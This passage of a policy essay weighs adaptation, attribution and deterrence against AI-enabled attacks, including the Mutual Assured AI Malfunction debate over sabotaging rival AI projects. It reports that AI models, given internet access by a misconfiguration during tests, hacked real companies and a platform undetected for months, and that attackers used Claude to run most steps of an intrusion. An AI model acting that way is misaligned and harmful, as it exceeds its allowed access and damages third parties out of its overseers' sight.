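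Much of the new money has come from AI companies. Besides the $100 million in free use, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and later offered another $35 million in credits. Credits can pay for finding flaws and writing patches, but not for replacing a hospital's old scanners.

Government funding has been uneven:

- DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H paid for the contest in automated repair, which Bernardi and colleagues cite as an example of preparing early.
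- A 2021 law provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity.
- For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the main federal cybersecurity agency by nearly $500 million.
- The administration's 2027 request would also cut the agency that develops medical countermeasures.

CyberScoop reports that the president signed a scaled-back executive order on AI security in June 2026. It also cites three security organizations that say defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

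Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They blame veto points that have built up in the federal government over decades, and think officials prefer to restrict AI companies because the president can do that alone. They argue that government must get better at ordinary policymaking. They may be right, but this is the weakest part of their case, because civil defense directors spent forty years waiting for the same improvement.

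This record could turn out better than that of shelters for two reasons. First, ordinary criminals attack computers every day, which Anthropic estimates costs perhaps $500 billion a year, so better security pays off even if no terrorist ever uses AI. Second, a government can make protection compulsory, as Switzerland did with shelters. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to provide security updates for products with digital parts, and its main duties apply from December 2027. But the act largely exempts volunteers, who maintain much of the code with the longest backlog.

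### When progress outruns preparation

Resilience also depends on the threat changing slowly enough for people to prepare. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, covers a harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measures their capabilities rather than what the public can get from them. Even so, a hospital that began an 18-month program in April to protect itself from Mythos would still have almost a year of work left in December, and it would now have to plan for stronger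 attackers.

Toner warns that adaptation may fail. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. Infrastructure operators might be too hard to reform in time. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI.

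She still prefers adaptation, and fast progress makes long-term restriction harder too. Fast progress also makes each month of delay more valuable to a defender who is nearly ready, but worth very little to one who has not started.

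## Deterrence in the nuclear and AI cases

During the Cold War the United States relied mainly on the threat of retaliation to prevent a Soviet nuclear attack, and much less on shelters and controls on uranium. Similar threats can still deter governments from AI-enabled attacks if the victim can identify the attacker. They have less effect on terrorists, or on criminals whom a foreign government protects, so defenses matter more against them. Some analysts also want to deter governments from building dangerously powerful AI at all, by threatening to sabotage the project.

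### What deterrence requires

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt credit the mutual threat of destruction with preventing catastrophic conflict for decades. The absence of a war doesn't prove them right, since leaders had other reasons to avoid one and were sometimes lucky. But no other American measure could have given Soviet leaders as strong a reason not to attack as the threat of destruction did.

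In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence. These include that the defender can tell when someone has crossed a line, has the means and the will to respond, and threatens consequences that outweigh the attacker's gain, and that the attacker cares about such consequences. For attacks that have already happened, the conditions amount to knowing who the attacker is, being able to threaten something of theirs, and making a threat they believe.

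| Attacker | Can the victim identify them? | What can a government threaten? | Why might the threat fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union with missiles | Almost certainly, within minutes | Cities, leaders, armed forces | Retaliating would invite further destruction |
| Hostile government using AI | Often, but slowly and with room for denial | Trade, networks, armed forces | A response could start a wider conflict |
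| Criminal group | Often by name, less often by person or country | Freedom, money, servers | Some countries shelter criminals |
| Terrorist group | Sometimes, especially if it claims the attack | Members' lives and freedom, sponsors | Members may accept death |

For an attacker who weighs costs, the threat works when:

chance of identification × chance of a response × cost of the response > chance of success × gain

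Suppose criminals expect a $1 million ransom from an attack that works half the time. If police identify one group in ten and punish half of those, deterring the criminals takes a punishment as bad for them as losing more than $10 million. If better backups cut the chance of success to 5 percent, a punishment equivalent to losing $1 million is enough. Strategists call this "deterrence by denial," where "denial" means making attacks fail rather than keeping the means of attack out of anyone's hands. It can also work on terrorists, because someone willing to die may still not want to attempt an attack that will probably fail.

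### How often victims find out who attacked them

Because a government under nuclear attack has satellites that detect launches and laboratories that analyze the debris, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) conclude in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a nuclear attacker could not expect to get away with it. The three, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, worry that AI could lead to cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that are very hard to trace, and could produce disinformation that hides the culprit.

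The best figures on attribution cover cyberattacks of every kind, with or without AI. Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, counted 41 ransomware attacks in European Union countries in 2025. In these attacks, criminals typically lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Public statements tied 23 of the attacks, or 56 percent, to a named group. That share is fairly high, partly because criminals who want a ransom usually say who they are. But most of the attributions did not name a country, and a group's name alone does not identify anyone police can arrest.

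EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, from the same research project, shows that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or more. Four months is fast enough for sanctions or an indictment, but too slow for a government that has to decide within days whether to retaliate for a blackout.

Governments also hide behind other groups. NoName057(16), which floods websites with traffic until they stop working, appeared in March 2022 and passed for a group of pro-Russian volunteers. In December 2025 the United States and its partners said that a center created on behalf of the Kremlin had set the group up and helped select its targets. Some Chinese state hackers may use ransomware to make their spying look like crime. Rottinger and colleagues also found no case in 2025 in which several countries jointly attributed a specific attack on an EU member.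 Countries have a harder time organizing joint punishment when they haven't agreed on who was responsible.

Evidence on attacks carried out by AI is limited to a few cases. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* describes a September 2025 intrusion, in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude, as the first confirmed case of an AI agent handling most of the steps. According to Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. A company that hosts a model can see what its customers ask for, which gives investigators evidence they lack in most cyberattacks. Investigators don't have this evidence when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

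Several accidents in 2026 were less encouraging. During security tests, a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models access to the internet, and they broke into three real companies. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the first intrusion happened in April and that neither Anthropic nor the victims knew of the hacks until late July. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests* reports instead that two of the victims thought they were facing a highly sophisticated human attacker. Either way, the victims did not identify the source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI staff learned of a second escape by their own models only after Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. Nobody in these cases was trying to frame someone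 else or cover their tracks, as a hostile government might.

There have been too few biological attacks to calculate a rate, but the anthrax investigation took more than eight years. With a contagious disease, investigators might first have to establish that an attack had occurred, since a release could look like a natural outbreak.

### Punishing criminals, terrorists and governments

Police can disrupt cybercrime even when they cannot reach the leaders. In November 2025, an operation involving 11 countries took down 1,025 servers that criminals used. The effect may not last. That July, police in Europe and the United States had acted against NoName057(16), arresting two people and issuing seven arrest warrants. Within a week the group was back, carrying out more attacks and focusing more on critical infrastructure. Russia gives many cybercriminals a safe haven, so the threat of prison does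 little to deter those who stay there.

The threat of retaliation against governments that might give terrorists a bomb has no close equivalent for AI. An open-weight model may have millions of users, and its publisher did not choose to arm any particular one. Governments could still penalize a developer for publishing a dangerous model, but that is regulation and would not deter the terrorists themselves.

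Hostile governments have much more to lose, and the remaining difficulty is convincing them that a response will come. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American posture on attacks against AI systems a significant gap. It recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if another government steals a model's weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Officials would follow a detailed, largely classified policy, and the public version would be less specific.

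### When defense provokes an arms race

The Cold War objection to missile defense was that the Soviet Union needed to be able to retaliate and would add missiles to keep that ability. Ransomware gangs don't depend on vulnerable hospitals for their own safety, so a hospital that repairs its software doesn't threaten them, though they may look for another flaw or another victim. Repairs are also hard to limit to one country, since a fix to a widely used operating system protects Chinese hospitals as well as American ones.

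The objection could apply again if AI helped one nuclear power escape retaliation by another. A commentary from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, discusses whether AI could reveal submarines that now survive by hiding, though it predicts that AI will also improve camouflage and decoys. It also discusses whether Golden Dome might lead rivals to automate their nuclear forces. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

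Cyber defense could cause a milder version of the same problem. A country that was nearly immune to foreign hackers could attack other countries' power grids with less fear of retaliation. No country is close to such immunity, so this risk is a poor reason to leave a water plant unprotected.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for rival governments. Under MAIM, each government holds back from a race to superintelligence because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task.

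Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government in sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, and that one that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would act before the project was finished. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Knowing this, each government would prefer limits and inspections to a race. The researchers say that they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not advocating attacks.

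In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the main critics of MAIM. They point out that MAIM relies on preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. MAIM therefore doesn't require attribution, because sabotage can wreck a training run whether or not the victim knows who did it. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That comparison is less reassuring than they intend, since inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 strikes. A government whose AI project was sabotaged might likewise rebuild it in secret.

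Detection is difficult even before anyone attacks. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that counting chips and data centers reveals how close a rival is to superintelligence. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that relied heavily on better methods and needed less hardware. The United States might miss an advance like that, or might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly. The Modern War Institute commentary contrasts this with the first Soviet atomic test, which Western aircraft detected by catching radioactive particles in paper filters, though some senior American officials still refused to believe it.

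Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would at least push governments toward inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a convincing threat to obtain them.

The red line is also disputed. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human researchers. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could respond, and that a developer can approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a threat can work without an exact threshold. They note that American generals have suggested a sufficiently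 destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has taken down the US power grid. However, the gradual automation of research has no moment as obvious as a national blackout.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite conclusion from the same American nuclear threat. If a damaging cyberattack might lead to nuclear war, China may not dare to sabotage an American data center, so MAIM would not work as a deterrent. They also expect developers to be able to spread training across many sites, hide it, or rebuild after an attack.

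Abecassis adds that developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects without halting either.

The threat of delay may not deter a government much when the prize is so large. Suppose a government would spend $100 billion on a project and values success at $10 trillion. If sabotage costs it only the project, a 95 percent chance of being stopped still leaves an expected payoff of $500 billion, five times the cost. The chance of being stopped would have to exceed 99 percent for the expected payoff to fall below the cost. If rivals also inflicted $10 trillion of other damage whenever they stopped the project, a chance of about 50 percent would be enough to make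 it not worthwhile. These figures are invented, and cautious leaders might give up sooner, but the example shows why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to threaten much more than data centers.

That makes escalation the most serious objection. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side watching the other for signs that it had to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed steps of escalation would give governments a chance to back down. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it slows a rival and forces it to spend money on protection. Their point about the race is fair, but under MAIM governments would also prepare attacks and treat them as legitimate. MAIM probably reduces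 the risk of war only if the inspections follow.

### Whether to harden data centers

MAIM works only while data centers remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare the ABM Treaty to an agreement not to fortify them. They also want data centers built away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals might be able to threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

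Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side knowing that a first strike could not prevent retaliation. He wants the United States instead to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War to argue for a more resilient AI industry.

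Both camps can cite the nuclear record because, under assured destruction, cities had to stay exposed so that neither government would risk a war, while missiles had to survive so that each could retaliate. A data center is like a city if its exposure keeps a government from trying to dominate its rivals, and like a missile silo if the government needs it to defend itself, though the same data center could be both.

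American policy advice in 2026 leans toward protecting data centers. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls keeping them running a national security priority, because government and infrastructure increasingly depend on the AI systems inside them. As a country relies more on data centers, it will be harder to persuade its leaders to leave these buildings exposed.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that a system of mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to prevent misuse by keeping models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt the work. A country could try to meet both requirements by protecting its model weights from theft while leaving its data centers vulnerable to missiles. But the measures that keep thieves out of a network also make covert sabotage harder, which would leave rivals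 with more dangerous options, such as missile strikes.
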